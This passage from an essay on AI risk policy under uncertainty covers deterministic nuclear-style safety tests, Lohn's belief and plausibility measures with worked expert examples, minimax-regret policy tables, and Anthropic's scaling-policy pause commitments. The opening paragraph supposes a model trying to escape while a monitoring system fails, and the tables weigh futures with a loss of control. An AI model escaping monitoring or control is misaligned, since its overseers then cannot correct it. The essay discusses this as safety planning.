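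Nuclear regulators also use a test that needs no probabilities. They specify a severe accident, such as a burst coolant pipe, and assume that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The reactor passes if it stays within fixed limits. An AI company could likewise assume that a model is trying to escape and that one monitoring system has failed, then test whether the remaining safeguards stop it. Touzet and colleagues recommend using both kinds of analysis, but think today's AI is too opaque for strong guarantees. The test also depends on regulators choosing the right accidents, and before Three Mile Island they had neglected small leaks.

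### Belief and plausibility

In May 2026 Lohn proposed that experts report their ignorance separately from their estimate of the risk. In his example, someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so what Lohn calls the belief, the degree to which the evidence supports rolling a star, is 1/6. At most four faces have stars, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the unseen faces are like the seen ones would give a probability of 1/3.

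An expert on AI can divide a judgement into three parts that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

Suppose two experts, Dana and Omar, both give a 25% probability of catastrophe:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
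| Omar | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Dana and Omar both give a probability of 25%. Dana claims to know everything relevant, so she sees no point in further research. Omar has almost no evidence, and research could move his estimate to nearly any value. A government that hears only "25%" can't tell whether to pay for research before making a decision that is hard to reverse.

The three parts can also show where people disagree. Lohn calculates that two people who give probabilities of 25% and 0.1% could both have a belief of 0.05%. They would agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it.

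These figures are less helpful to a government that has to act now. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. Dana's figures are all above 10%, but Omar's run from 0.1% to 99.7%, so they don't settle whether to adopt it. A government that acted only on belief would ignore new dangers until strong evidence arrived. If it acted on plausibility, it might have to pay for radio silence to avoid provoking aliens, because there is little evidence against that danger either. If it used the probability, it would be back to the 25% it started with.

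Omar's 25% is also fragile because it is a ratio of two tiny amounts of evidence. If N fell from 0.003 to 0.001, his probability would double to 50%, though he would be almost as ignorant as before. Another common rule divides ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would put his probability at about 50% even with N at 0.003.

Combining the judgments of several experts requires more choices. Lohn gives an example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they treat the remaining 85% and 80% as unknown, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, their combined belief in catastrophe is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same research, as many in AI have, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging.

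Lohn calls these varied results an important shortcoming and admits that experts may be no better at judging belief than probability. But his main recommendation is to keep asking for the probability and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side, and officials can do that without the arithmetic.

### Choosing a policy for several futures

A government can also compare policies without assigning any probabilities. It lists several possible futures, estimates how each policy would do in each one, and looks for a policy that does acceptably in all of them. In one version of this method, called minimax regret, an analyst calculates how much worse each policy does in each future than the best policy for that future, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

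Suppose a government is choosing between light rules for AI, strict licensing, and compulsory reporting with standby powers to impose licensing later. These invented scores show the total harm, including lost benefits:

| Future | Light rules | Strict licensing | Reporting and standby powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to control | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| AI slowly becomes hard to control | 80 | 10 | 20 |
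| AI quickly becomes hard to control | 100 | 20 | 50 |

Light rules could turn out 80 points worse than the best policy, and strict licensing 40 points worse. Standby powers would be at most 30 points worse, so the government would choose them.

Critics object that people still have to judge probabilities when they choose which futures to compare. Suppose someone adds a future in which a sudden loss of control happens before officials can use their standby powers. Light rules score 100 in that future, licensing 20 and standby powers 90, where higher is worse. Standby powers could now be 70 points worse than the best policy, so licensing becomes the preferred policy. People would add this future only if they thought it likely enough to matter, and leaving it out amounts to treating its probability as close to zero.

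The critics are right, but the table can still make their disagreement easier to settle. Suppose the only two possibilities are that AI is easy to control or that there is a sudden loss of control, with probability p. The two policies do equally well on average when

10 × (1 − p) + 90p = 40 × (1 − p) + 20p, so p = 0.3

Someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both prefer standby powers, because they only need to agree that it is below 30%.

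Under its scaling policy, Anthropic promises to delay its models in some futures but not others. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay them until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its leading competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to match those safeguards, delaying if necessary. In a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic writes in the policy's introduction that it changed its approach because a situation in which careful developers pause and careless ones carry on looks likely enough to prepare for.
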